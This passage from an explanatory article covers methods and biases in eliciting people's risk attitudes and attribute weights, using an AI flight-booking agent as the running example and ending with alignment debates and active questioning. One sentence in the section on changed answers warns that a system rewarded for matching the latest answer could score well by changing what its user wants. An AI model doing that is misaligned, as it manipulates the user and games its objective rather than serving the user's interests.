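A different question produced a larger gap. The students gave the chance of 24 years in full health that they considered as good as a 35% chance of 24 years in the poor state, with death as the alternative in both gambles. The median answer was 17%, which gives the poor state a utility of 0.17/0.35, or about 0.49, instead of 0.68. A health service would value a cure for the condition much more highly if it used 0.49 than if it used 0.68.

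The sure option is the likely cause, because people tend to give extra weight to an outcome that is certain, which psychologists call the certainty effect. Farquhar describes an experiment in which many people preferred $45 for sure to a 50% chance of $100, but preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a 10% chance of $45. If the utility of $0 is zero, the first choice implies that u(45) is more than half of u(100) and the second implies that it is less than half, so no utility function fits both. Most of the people who had contradicted themselves were mildly embarrassed when they learned of it, but very few wanted to change their choices. Andreoni and Sprenger (2011), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility described choices well when outcomes were far from certain, but failed near certainty for about 40% of their subjects.

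Numbers mentioned earlier in the interview also affect answers, because people start from such an anchor and adjust too little. Johnson and Schkade (1989), in *Bias in Utility Assessments*, gave subjects explicit anchors and found that these could change both the size and the direction of the bias. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects* reports that they first asked whether a person would prefer a fixed amount to a gamble, and that this question affected the certainty equivalent the person then gave. A booking agent that first asks "Would you take $200 instead?" may therefore help produce the preference it then records.

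Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, showed that answers also depend on the size of the probabilities and prizes, whether gains are mixed with losses, the surrounding story, and whether the person takes on a risk or passes it to someone else. The last effect is easy to introduce by accident. "What would you sell this gamble for?" and "What would you pay for it?" can produce different certainty equivalents because people tend to favour whatever they already hold. Farquhar suggests that sellers name a reserve price for an auction, because anyone who overstates it risks losing a good sale.

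### Correcting the answers

One remedy is to avoid sure amounts. In *Lottery Equivalents*, McCord and de Neufville (1986) proposed comparing gambles only with other gambles, as in the question about the 35% chance. To measure the utility of $400, the analyst asks what chance of $1,000 is as good as a 50% chance of $400, and divides the answer by 0.5. When Bleichrodt and colleagues assumed that each extra year of life was equally valuable, their two methods of this type gave results that did not differ significantly. However, these interviews are harder. Farquhar quotes a team who tried one procedure with paired gambles and reported that "fatigue and boredom are definite problems", even for experienced subjects.

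Another remedy is to keep the ordinary questions and correct the answers with prospect theory. If people treat the sure outcome as a reference point, a probability answer p implies this utility for it:

u = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λ × w⁻(1 − p))

Here w⁺ and w⁻ convert stated probabilities into the weights people give them for gains and losses, and λ measures how much more a loss counts than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman estimated λ at 2.25. With their estimates, the students' answer of 0.68 becomes a utility of about 0.40. The corresponding correction raises the gamble-only answer from 0.49 to about 0.70, so here the gap between the two answers reverses instead of closing.

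Bleichrodt and colleagues made 60 comparisons between pairs of methods. Under expected utility with equally valuable years, 44 of the differences were significant. Prospect theory with the published estimates reduced this to 33, and estimates fitted to the students' own answers reduced it to 15. The last result overstates how well the theory performs, because the same answers were used to fit it and to test it. Andreoni and Sprenger's data led them to reject prospect theory's account of how people weigh probabilities. An analyst would be unwise to apply a standard correction to one person's answers without asking that person whether the result looks right.

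Farquhar advises using more than one method and discussing any disagreement between them, which is less elegant but probably safer. In one computer-assisted version, the person answers a question, the program shows other pairs of gambles that the answer implies are equally good, and the person adjusts the answer until they agree with all the pairs. This makes the answers consistent but can't guarantee that the person had a settled preference beforehand.

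### Setting an AI system's attitude to risk

Paté-Cornell (2025) argues in *Alignment of AI Systems' Risk Attitudes, and Four Real-Life Examples* that software that recommends or acts has an attitude to risk, whether or not anybody chose it. Software that only reports facts does not need one. She defines the attitude as −U″(x)/U′(x), which measures how sharply the utility curve bends. For an exponential curve with risk tolerance R, this equals 1/R at every x, so a risk tolerance of $1,200 gives 1/1,200 per dollar.

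The traveller's choice between flights B and C shows what goes wrong if the agent's attitude to risk differs from the traveller's. Suppose the trip is worth $1,000 to the traveller and has an 8% chance of falling through. We ignore the fact that C is an hour faster and assume that the traveller's curve also holds for losses.

| Flight | Trip goes ahead (92%) | Trip falls through (8%) | Average | Certainty equivalent for the traveller |
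|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, $500, non-refundable | +$500 | −$500 | $420 | $381 |
| C, $560, refundable | +$440 | $0 | $405 | $398 |

An agent that maximises average money buys ticket B, even if it has every fact right, including the 8%. But ticket C is better for the traveller, whose risk tolerance is $1,200.

Paté-Cornell writes that there is no "right" risk attitude in the way that there are right facts, so somebody has to find out the decision maker's risk attitude and set the system to match. That requires being able to see and change the system's risk setting. In one of her cases, a patient's mammogram and needle biopsy were essentially negative but left some fuzziness in the image, and an AI system recommended a surgical test. The patient, who was less risk averse than the system, got a second opinion and declined the test. Twenty-five years later she had no cancer. Paté-Cornell takes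 this as showing that she decided correctly, but the good outcome alone cannot show that. The patient also had information about her own health and family that the system lacked, so part of the difference between her decision and the system's recommendation came from the probabilities rather than risk attitude.

Her other cases show why one risk setting may not be enough. A skipper's willingness to take risks can change during a race as rivals do better or worse than expected. For self-driving cars, she imagines a knob that lets a passenger set the level of risk aversion, but notes the liability problem if the car crashes on a risky setting. For drones that can attack without human direction, she wants commanders to be able to observe and stop attacks according to their own preferences.

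Paté-Cornell assumes a system with an explicit utility function. A language model usually has none that an analyst could adjust, so developers describe the desired attitude to risk in the prompt. Mainali, Sureshbabu and colleagues (2025), in *Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices*, tested this on 1,000 insurance choices with three invented customers, whose risk tolerances were 0, 0.5 and 1. GPT-4 and GPT-5 matched the choices assigned to these customers about as well as an older kind of system that looks up similar past cases, which did slightly better for the customer with a tolerance of 0.5. But the risk tolerances are labels on a scale from cautious to bold, and a statistical model supplied the choices treated as correct. Even if a model can act cautious on request, it still needs information about how cautious a particular person is.

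### Adding up the attributes

The second kind of judgment is about trade-offs between attributes. Analysts usually represent these with an additive value function, which scores an outcome x on each attribute and adds up the weighted scores:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x₁) + w₂v₂(x₂) + … + wₙvₙ(xₙ)

Each vᵢ runs from 0 at the worst level in a stated range to 1 at the best, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. The formula ranks outcomes that are certain. Using it to rank gambles requires stronger assumptions and a measure of the person's attitude to risk.

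The additive formula is valid only if the attributes are preferentially independent, that is, if the rate at which the decision maker would trade one attribute for another does not depend on the levels of the rest. (With only two attributes, a somewhat stronger condition applies.) Refundability does not fully meet this condition, because the right to a refund is worth more on an expensive ticket. The traveller might accept six extra hours to get it on an $800 ticket but only two on a $200 one. The additive formula is good enough when only one flight is refundable, but if several refundable flights had very different fares, the agent should combine price and refundability into a single attribute, such as the expected cost after refunds.

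To weight the attributes, the analyst finds each one's swing weight, which is the importance of moving it from its worst to its best level within the stated range. The traveller imagines a flight that costs $800, takes 20 hours and is non-refundable. The analyst asks which improvement they would make first: cutting the price to $200, cutting the time to 6 hours, or making the ticket refundable. The traveller picks time, which gets 100 points. They judge the price improvement to be 80% as valuable as the time improvement, so price gets 80. Refundability gets 40. Dividing by the total of 220 gives weights of 0.455 for time, 0.364 for price and 0.182 for refundability.

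If every dollar counts equally and so does every hour, the price score is (800 − price)/600 and the time score is (20 − hours)/14:

| Flight | Price score | Time score | Refundability score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: $300, 16 hours | 0.83 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.43 |
| B: $500, 9 hours | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0 | 0.54 |
| C: $560, 8 hours | 0.40 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.72 |

Flight C wins clearly. If the agent forgets refundability and uses only the other two weights, B narrowly beats C, by 0.659 to 0.654.

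Converting the weights into money shows why. Eighty points correspond to $600, so a point is worth $7.50. An hour is worth 100/14 points, or about $54. Flight C costs $60 more than B and saves one hour, so it scores slightly lower than B on price and time alone.

By the same conversion, refundability is worth $300, and the agent should read that figure back to the traveller. With an 8% chance of cancelling, the average refund on flight C is about $45, so even a cautious traveller may decide that 40 points was too many. The choice wouldn't change, because C stays ahead of B as long as refundability is worth more than about $6.

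### Other ways to get weights

The quickest method is direct rating, in which people say how important each attribute is. In a well-known version, the psychologist Ward Edwards's simple multiattribute rating technique (SMART), people give the least important attribute 10 points and the others multiples of that. The weakness of direct rating is that people can call money twice as important as time without knowing whether the fares differ by $5 or $500, but each weight in the formula applies to a particular difference.

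The analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, breaks the judgment into pairs. For each pair of attributes, the decision maker says how many times more important one is than the other, on a scale from 1 to 9. Suppose the traveller rates time over price at 2, price over refundability at 3, and time over refundability at 4. These answers don't quite fit together, since 2 × 3 is 6. The method puts them in a matrix, with the reciprocals for the reverse comparisons:

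| | Time | Price | Refundability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Price | 1/2 | 1 | 3 |
| Refundability | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1 |

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector. With three attributes, this amounts to taking the cube root of the product of each row and rescaling the results to add up to 1, which gives 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12. The consistency ratio, which measures how badly the answers conflict, is about 0.02 here, well below the usual limit of 0.1. The redundancy exposes careless answers, but the questions are still about importance in general, and even perfectly consistent answers can describe the wrong thing. In its original form, the method also rescales the alternatives' scores to add up to 1, so adding a new alternative can reverse the order of two old ones.

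In conjoint analysis, a technique from market research, people rate or choose between complete alternatives, such as a $400 refundable flight of 12 hours and a $300 non-refundable one of 15, instead of stating weights. A statistical model then finds the weights that best reproduce their answers. The choices resemble real ones and show the actual level of each attribute, but the method needs many answers, and someone who tires and starts looking only at the price will appear to care only about price.

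A trade-off question measures the exchange rate directly. The agent could ask how much a nine-hour flight would have to cost before the traveller preferred flight A. If the answer is $675, seven hours are worth $375, or about $54 each, which agrees with the swing weights. These questions are precise, but people find them hard. The method also has its own bias. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, found that trade-off judgments gave the most important attribute more weight than direct ratings or swing weights did.

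People who can't give an exact weight may still be able to give a range. Salo and Hämäläinen (2004), in *Preference Programming*, review methods that accept statements such as "between half and twice as important" and then look for dominance. One alternative dominates another if it scores at least as well for every combination of weights that the statements allow. Keep time at 100 points, and suppose the traveller puts price somewhere between 60 and 120 and refundability between 20 and 60. In points, C's lead over B is

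100 × (1/14) − price weight × (60/600) + refundability weight

Even in the worst case, with a price weight of 120 and a refundability weight of 20, C leads by about 15 points. Its smallest lead over A is about 25 points. The agent can therefore book C without asking for anything more exact.

When no alternative dominates, the analyst can ask further questions or use a decision rule. One rule is to pick the alternative whose largest possible shortfall against any other is smallest. In simulations that Salo and Hämäläinen cite, rules based on central values tended to produce the smallest losses, but that result depended on assumptions such as uncorrelated alternatives. Intervals also take more work than they may seem to, because each one requires two numbers.

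### When the range changes and the weight does not

A swing weight belongs to a range. Suppose the agent drops refundability and, to make the scores easier to compare, measures price only over the fares on offer, from $300 to $560. Flight A's price score rises to 1, B's falls to 0.23 and C's to 0. If the agent keeps the weights of 100 for time and 80 for price, it makes this mistake:

| | A | B | C |
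|---|---|---|---|
| Price range $200–$800, price weight 80 | 0.529 | 0.659 | 0.654 |
| Price range $300–$560, price weight still 80 | 0.603 | 0.539 | 0.476 |
| Price range $300–$560, price weight 35 | 0.470 | 0.643 | 0.636 |

Flight A moves from last place to first, although neither the flights nor the traveller's wishes have changed. Eighty points now correspond to $260 instead of $600, which cuts the value of an hour from $54 to $23. Reducing the weight in proportion to the range, from 80 to about 35 (80 × 260/600), restores the original order.

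The arithmetic is simple, but people rarely get it right by intuition. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt (1978), in *Are Importance Weights Sensitive to the Range of Alternatives*, had students weigh six attributes of apartments and six of sites for a natural gas plant, and told them explicitly to take the ranges into account. The researchers then changed the range of one attribute, such as the number of break-ins per year, and asked for new weights. Twenty students completed both tasks, which gave 40 sets of revised weights. Only one revision was the right size. The weight of the altered attribute moved in the right direction in 19 cases, in the wrong direction in 16 and not at all in 5.

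The correct changes were mostly small, so the students may have missed them. A second experiment made the change hard to miss. Students saw three cars described by gas mileage and weight, with importance weights of 0.667 for mileage and 0.333 for car weight. Then every car's mileage doubled, while the mileage scores stayed the same. The ratio of the importance weights should have gone from 2:1 to 4:1, making them 0.8 and 0.2. Of 34 students asked whether the weights should change, 24 said no and five gave the right answer. Another group was told that the weights should change. Two-thirds of their 21 usable answers changed the weights in the wrong direction, though the researchers suspected that the wording had confused the students.

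These students may not have been careless. Most people think of importance as lasting, and it seems odd that safety should matter less because today's cars are about equally safe. Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt suggest that people have a plausible range in mind when they judge importance, and see no reason to revise it when the list of options changes.

Asking about swings helps people adjust their weights to an attribute's range, but they still don't adjust fully. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, collects results on an index that is 1 when people adjust weights fully to a new range and 0 when they don't adjust at all. In Fischer's experiments, direct ratings scored 0.12, swing weights 0.62 and trade-off questions between 0.63 and 0.78. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* also found the analytic hierarchy process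 and direct ratings significantly less sensitive to range than swing weights and trade-offs. Von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, tested direct ratios and a procedure that estimates weights by regression, as conjoint analysis can. Weights adjusted too little under both methods, but came closer to full adjustment under the regression procedure.

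How often this leads to a bad choice depends on how close the alternatives are. In Gabrielli and von Winterfeldt's first experiment, using the students' weights instead of the correct ones changed the top-ranked alternative in only 3 of 40 cases. For the flights, a partial correction would be enough, because any price weight below 65 puts B back ahead of A. The risk is greatest when a heavily weighted attribute hardly varies among the alternatives, because stretching a small difference over the full scale makes it look decisive.

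Monat proposes avoiding the adjustment by fixing each scale in advance. The decision maker names an excellent price and a terrible one, regardless of the options available, and then rates importance as usual. Monat tested this on 42 graduate students and staff with three cars priced within $200 of one another. One, a Saturn, cost $100 more than a Cavalier but had slightly better mileage and style. The Cavalier ranked above the Saturn in 14% of people's answers under swing weights and narrow scales, and in none under the wide scales.

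A buyer who cares more about $100 than about one mile per gallon and a little style could reasonably hold the Cavalier ranking, which Monat treats as an error. The experiments also concentrated on the situation in which narrow scales do worst. And the range people have in mind when they rate importance may differ from the one they name when asked for excellent and terrible prices.

The wide scale and the swing question work well together. If the agent asks about swings from $800 to $200 and stores that range with the answer, it can apply the same weights to tomorrow's fares. If it needs a different range, it can rescale the weight by formula instead of asking the traveller to do it. Edwards and a colleague rescaled weights by hand in 1977 for nuclear waste sites, after experts had given weights for ranges much wider than those of the sites under consideration.

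## When answers do not reflect settled preferences

Many psychologists doubt that people always have a preference for the interviewer to measure. Paul Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often construct their preferences while they are answering. He quotes a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic thinks the evidence on preferences best fits the third umpire's view.

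Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive consumer choice processes*, argue that people often have no well-defined preference in advance because their mental capacity is limited, so they construct one with whatever strategy suits the task. People find it easier to value things that are familiar. Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1992), in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, expect people to price groceries fairly easily, houses less easily, and an endangered species perhaps not at all.

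In an experiment that Slovic, Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published in 1979, participants judged how serious a death from a given cause was for society, as a multiple of a standard loss. The standard was $1,000,000 for one group and $10,000 for the other. For a death caused by alcohol, the average multiples were 0.91 and 0.89, which put the loss at about $910,000 in one group and $8,900 in the other. Across 34 causes of death, the two groups' averages had a correlation of 0.94. People seem to have had a stable view of which deaths were worse, but no view of what any of them was worth in dollars. An analyst who had questioned only one group would have seen orderly answers and no sign of this inconsistency.

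### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

The best-known evidence comes from Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*. They showed 173 students pairs of bets with similar average payoffs, such as these:

- Safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (average $3.95).
- Long shot: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 (average $3.94).

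Each pair contained a safer bet and a long shot, and the students chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each. Anyone who prefers the safer bet should ask more for it, but 73% of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet.

A second experiment used buying prices, which tend to be lower. In a third, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before they gave final ones. The reversals continued:

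| Share of answers | Selling prices, imaginary bets | Buying prices, imaginary bets | Selling prices, real money |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Chose safer bet, priced it higher | 8.5% | 26.1% | 25.0% |
| (b) Chose safer bet, priced long shot higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
| (c) Chose long shot, priced safer bet higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| (d) Chose long shot, priced it higher | 45.9% | 34.1% | 38.1% |

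Could careless mistakes explain this? Suppose people truly prefer the safer bet with probability p, and make mistakes at one fixed rate when choosing and another when pricing. The four shares should then satisfy

p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is at most 0.25, when p is one half. The data give 0.29, 0.27 and 0.31, so no value of p fits, whatever the error rates. The nearest possible value, one half, would make rows (b) and (c) equal, but in the first experiment they were 42.5% and 3.1%.

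One student in Lichtenstein and Slovic's interview transcript showed the same pattern. He had chosen the safer bet over the long shot all three times, but each time he had priced it lower, at 400 points against 500, 650 and 550 for the long shot. His answers were consistent within each type of question and contradictory only between the two types.

Loomes and Pogrebna (2017) point out in *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?* that more flexible kinds of noise can produce some of this pattern. For example, people might pick either bet half the time when choosing between the two. When choosing between a bet and a sure sum of cash, they might take the long shot 27% of the time and the safer bet only 7% of the time, because they are less sure what the long shot is worth. By chance alone, about 13% will choose the long shot over the cash, the cash over the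 safer bet, and the safer bet over the long shot (0.27 × 0.93 × 0.5), while fewer than 3% will show the opposite cycle.

Their own experiment shows that this isn't enough. They offered 184 people a 25% chance of £50 or an 80% chance of £12. Participants chose between the two bets eight times, and between each bet and various sums of cash four times, from which the researchers inferred what each bet was worth to them. They also stated each bet's value directly, using a slider. The inferred values contradicted the choices between the bets for only 13 people, 12 of them in the usual direction. The slider values contradicted the choices for 118 people, 117 of them in the usual direction. Eighty-five people valued the £50 bet at more than £12, the most the other bet could pay, and still chose the £12 bet all eight times.

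The slider answers were also internally consistent. People who gave one long shot a high value tended to give another a high value, with a rank correlation of 0.92. But the correlation between the slider value and the inferred value of the same long shot was only 0.17. Loomes and Pogrebna decline to call either set of answers the true preferences.

Slovic's explanation is that people give more weight to money when they have to answer in money. Reversals also occur without risk. When people considered $1,600 in 18 months and $2,500 in five years, 74% chose the earlier payment, but 75% put a higher price on the later one. Economists eventually eliminated reversals in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. So people can learn to answer consistently, but that doesn't show which of their original answers was right.

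### The same dilemma on different days

Answers also change when the question stays the same. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the number of dependent children, the years of life a transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Participants completed up to five sessions over up to two weeks, making 60 choices in each. Six of the questions appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features rearranged so that people would not recognise them. The results cover the 404 people who passed every attention check and completed at least three sessions.

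On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated question 6–20% of the time, depending on the question. They were steadiest when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient and less steady when the features were evenly split. People who took longer to answer also changed their answers more often. The researchers conclude that the changes are not just random noise, but an ordinary model of random error also predicts more changes when a choice is close, which weakens the evidence for their conclusion.

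To look for changes in how people decided, they then fitted a logistic model, which predicts choices from the patients' features, for each person and session, and checked how often models from different sessions agreed. Agreement fell slightly as the gap between sessions grew (a rank correlation of −0.12). The researchers split participants at the median on both measures, which put 147 people in the more stable half on both and 153 in the less stable half on both. The more stable group came to rely on fewer features over time, while the less stable group kept using many features but shifted the importance they gave to each. Some of this shift may not be real, since a model fitted to 60 noisy answers will differ between sessions even if the person's values don't.

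Whatever the cause, instability made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. In three of four tests, predictions for the unstable group also got worse as time passed after training.

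Keswani and colleagues could not tell from the choices why anyone had changed. Someone who uses fewer features in the fifth session may be tired or may have worked out what matters to them. A developer should probably ignore the change if it comes from tiredness and adopt it if it comes from reflection.

### Four explanations for a changed answer

Say the traveller prefers flight B to flight A on Monday, and A to B on Thursday. At least four explanations fit those two answers, and each calls for a different response from the booking agent:

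| Explanation | What more questions would reveal | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | The answer varies around a steady proportion, even with identical wording | A utility with an error term |
| Framing | The answer follows the wording, and changes back when the wording does | Nothing until someone redesigns the question |
| A change of mind | The new answer lasts, and the traveller can explain it | The new preference, with its date |
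| Options that are hard to compare | The traveller calls neither better, and a small improvement to one doesn't settle it | An incomplete ordering |

A common error term assumes that people usually choose the better option and make more mistakes when the options are close:

P(choose B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(B) − V(A))))

Here V is the value of each flight and β measures how reliable the answers are. B is worth about $175 more than A, based on the traveller's earlier answers. If β is 0.008 per dollar, the traveller will choose B 80% of the time. Two separate answers will then disagree 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even though the preference is clear and hasn't changed. With a difference of $10, the traveller would choose B 52% of the time and two answers would disagree about half the time.

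An error term doesn't help with framing. If Loomes and Pogrebna had collected a hundred slider answers from each person instead of four, they would have estimated the value more precisely, but it would still have contradicted the person's choices. Farquhar's advice to compare methods applies here. If the system has to pick one format, a choice between complete flights is closest to the decision it will make. Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), in *Measuring Constructed Preferences*, likewise say that the right way to measure depends on the purpose, such as designing something or predicting behaviour.

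When a user's answer changes, the agent should record when and why, partly because many apparent changes of preference are changes of belief. If the meeting has moved to the evening, the traveller may now accept a slower flight while caring about punctuality as much as before. The agent should then update the facts and leave the preference alone. If a miserable overnight flight has made the traveller dislike long journeys more, the preference itself has changed. The agent shouldn't always follow the newest answer, though, because the traveller may have been tired when giving it. If only the latest answer counts, a system can also score well by changing what its user wants.

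### When a small bonus doesn't settle it

Some choices stay hard after plenty of thought. Suppose the meeting falls on the weekend of the traveller's father's 80th birthday, and the traveller can't say that either trip is better. If the two were equally good, a $50 discount on the flight to the meeting should make that trip better, but the traveller finds the decision just as hard with the discount. So the traveller neither prefers one trip nor is indifferent between them, which violates the completeness axiom of expected utility theory. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that such options may be "on a par", meaning that people can compare them even though neither is better and they aren't equally good.

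An analyst can represent this with a range of weights. Score each option from 0 to 10 on work and money and on family, and suppose the traveller accepts any weight on work and money from 0.4 to 0.6, with the rest on family. As with dominance in the previous section, one option ranks above another only if it does better at every weight in the range. The totals change in a straight line as the weight changes, so checking the two ends is enough:

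| Option | Work and money | Family | Total at weight 0.4 | Total at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 9 | 3 | 5.40 | 6.60 |
| Meeting with $50 discount | 9.1 | 3 | 5.44 | 6.66 |
| Birthday | 3 | 9 | 6.60 | 5.40 |
| Birthday, joining the meeting by video | 6 | 8 | 7.20 | 6.80 |

The discounted meeting ranks above the ordinary one at both ends, but neither can be ranked against the birthday, because the birthday ranks above both at one end and below both at the other. No utility function that gives each option a single number can reproduce this pattern. If the ordinary meeting and the birthday had equal numbers, the discounted meeting would have to rank above the birthday.

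Although the ordering is incomplete, going to the birthday and joining the meeting by video still ranks above every other option at both ends. Without that option, the agent could only explain the conflict and leave the choice to the traveller.

More questions could have narrowed the range in the flight example, but here there may be no exact weight to find. Forced choices can't reliably distinguish this case from noise, because in both cases answers flip and barely respond to a $50 change. To tell them apart, the interviewer has to let people say "I can't compare these".

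An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid being exploited by refusing any option that is worse than one it has already given up. Without this rule, the traveller might swap the discounted meeting for the birthday, then swap the birthday for the ordinary meeting, and end up $50 worse off. The rule allows the first swap but not the second.

### Are preferences the right target for AI?

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) draw a much broader conclusion from problems like these, that preferences are the wrong basic target for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values. Much alignment work treats those values as preferences that a system should learn and satisfy. They argue that people derive their preferences from their values and their reasons for acting. A list of choices doesn't contain those reasons, so it is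 a poor guide to what someone would want in a new situation. A single utility score also assumes that people can always trade one value against another.

They add that expected utility theory can't fill the gap, because it covers how to act on preferences but not which preferences are worth having. They also argue that rationality doesn't require complete preferences, given rules like the one about swaps. When someone's preferences change through age, habit or pressure from others, the theory doesn't determine which version an AI system should serve.

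"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that a system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate. A good assistant, for example, would admit when it is unsure what its user wants, help the user think through a hard choice without pretending to know the answer, and refuse to help harm others. The paper argues that current training already relies partly on such standards. The people who rate a chatbot's replies usually judge how well each reply follows instructions, rather than saying what they want for themselves.

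This is a persuasive case against treating every choice as a direct measure of someone's values, but elicitation is still necessary. Somebody has to ask people which standards they accept, and those answers may depend on wording too. A good assistant still has to find out whether its user would pay $200 to save seven hours. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that assistants must learn individual preferences, and that a single score can be adequate for narrow tasks such as travel planning. Their objection therefore applies much more to an assistant that advises on the birthday than to one that compares fares.

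*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing preferences with "thick models of value". Philosophers call a concept thick if it both describes and evaluates, as "honest" does, and thin if it only evaluates, as "better" does. A thick model would record what a person values, why, and how that value relates to others. It should distinguish a wish for friendship from a habit of scrolling, even though the two look the same in a record of clicks. The paper also criticises written principles such as "be helpful" because they don't settle what a system should do when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam.

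Their main example is moral graph elicitation, a method in which a language model interviews people about a difficult case, such as how a chatbot should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. The aim is to get past slogans such as "pro-life" and "pro-choice" to what people would pay attention to in deciding what to say, such as whether the words are kind or supportive. Only "criteria, used in choice, which are not merely instrumental" count as values.

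A decision analyst would recognise much of this as separating ends from means. The newer work is more ambitious because it aims to guide institutions as well as individual decisions. However, Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They also warn that in long conversations with an AI system, it becomes hard to tell a user's own views from suggestions the user merely accepted. The same risk applies to interviews by a language model.

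### The analyst's reply

Decision analysts who accept that people construct preferences can still defend the interview by arguing that people construct them better with help. Gregory and colleagues make this case about surveys that ask the public what they would pay to protect a lake or a forest. They want survey designers to work as architects, who build a defensible statement of value, rather than as archaeologists, who uncover an existing one. Payne and colleagues use the same comparison and call for a "building code" of good practice.

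If no true value exists beforehand, nobody can check the result against one. Gregory and colleagues therefore judge an interview by how it was conducted. The interviewer should find out which aspects matter to people before asking for trade-offs, and help them consider several at once. The interviewer should also exclude considerations that the decision must legally or ethically ignore. For example, people may demand more compensation for an oil spill because they detest the company, even if only the damage is legally relevant.

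The evidence for this reply is encouraging but limited. *Eliciting public values for complex policy decisions* reports on two forums in which members of the West German public considered long-term energy policy. The values elicited by formal questions conflicted substantially with participants' intuitive judgments, and participants were eager to resolve the inconsistencies. *Toward an Improved Methodology to Construct and Reconcile Decision Analytic Preference Judgments* describes a training procedure meant to prevent the prominence effect, in which people give the most important attribute more weight when choosing than when stating trade-offs. The resulting weights appeared free of the effect, but the test involved only two oyster habitat managers.

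After the real-money experiment, Lichtenstein and Slovic interviewed 11 of the students who had reversed their preferences. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so only after the experimenter explained how someone could use their answers to keep taking points from them. Two refused to change anything. The experimenter became more directive with students who resisted, so the interviews show that pressure can produce consistency, but not that people had reached a considered view.

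In a stronger test, two analysts would independently interview the same person using different but reasonable methods, then ask months later whether the person still agreed with the results. If the two interviews led to similar weights, the analysts would have good grounds for using them. If the person answered confidently and consistently in each interview but the two sets of answers differed, the weights would depend too much on the analyst.

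The interview is most likely to mislead when it has to end with an exact number. A determined analyst could probably get the traveller to settle on a weight of exactly 0.5 for work and money. The meeting and the birthday would then tie at 6.0, and whether the traveller saw their father would depend on the $50 discount. An analyst who recorded a range of 0.4 to 0.6 would have a reason to keep looking for a better alternative, and might think of the video call.

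## Choosing which question to ask next

Most of the interviews described so far follow a fixed script, so they include questions that earlier answers have already settled. With too many questions, people tire and start to simplify. They lose patience even with pleasant interviews. In *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026), respondents rated an interview by an AI system as more engaging than a standard survey, yet many of them, especially those who had typed their answers, wanted the survey next time. Active elicitation means choosing each question based on the answers so far. According to Stanford's course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences*, this could cut the cost of collecting comparisons by 80%.

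### Halving the range

Suppose the booking agent leaves refundability aside and scores each flight by

V = w × time score + (1 − w) × price score

The ranges are the same as before, 20 to 6 hours and $800 to $200, and w could initially be anything from 0 to 1. Paying $600 × m more to save 14 × (1 − m) hours breaks even when w = m, so the agent can find out whether w is above or below any value m by asking about that trade. The traveller's true weight is 0.556, based on the earlier swing weights of 100 and 80, so an hour is worth about $54.

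| Would you pay | To save | Weight tested | Answer | Range left for w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | 7 hours | 0.5 | Yes | 0.5 to 1 |
| $450 | 3.5 hours | 0.75 | No | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| $375 | 5.25 hours | 0.625 | No | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| $337.50 | 6.1 hours | 0.5625 | No | 0.5 to 0.5625 |

Four answers shrink the range to a sixteenth of its original width and put the value of an hour between $43 and $55. After n answers the width is 1/2ⁿ, so seven questions determine the weight to within 0.01. An agent that picked the weights to test at random would need 30 questions, on average, to narrow the range as much as these four do.

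With more attributes, w becomes a list of weights, and the method goes by the name of cutting planes. Write φ(x) for the list of scores of alternative x. If the decision maker prefers x to y, then

w · (φ(x) − φ(y)) ≥ 0

The boundary of this condition is a plane through the space of possible weights, and the algorithm discards everything on the wrong side. If W is the set that remains, the algorithm next asks about the pair that guarantees the largest cut, whatever the answer:

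choose x and y to maximise min(volume of W where x is better, volume of W where y is better)

In an example from Stanford's course, a simulated car drove erratically before any comparisons, kept to its lane after 30 comparisons, and avoided collisions after 70.

The two options also need to involve a trade-off, or the answer is obvious in advance. In *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025) found that a standard method often paired its best candidate with one that was no better in any respect. They added a rule that each option must be better than the other in at least one respect.

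### Asking only what the choice depends on

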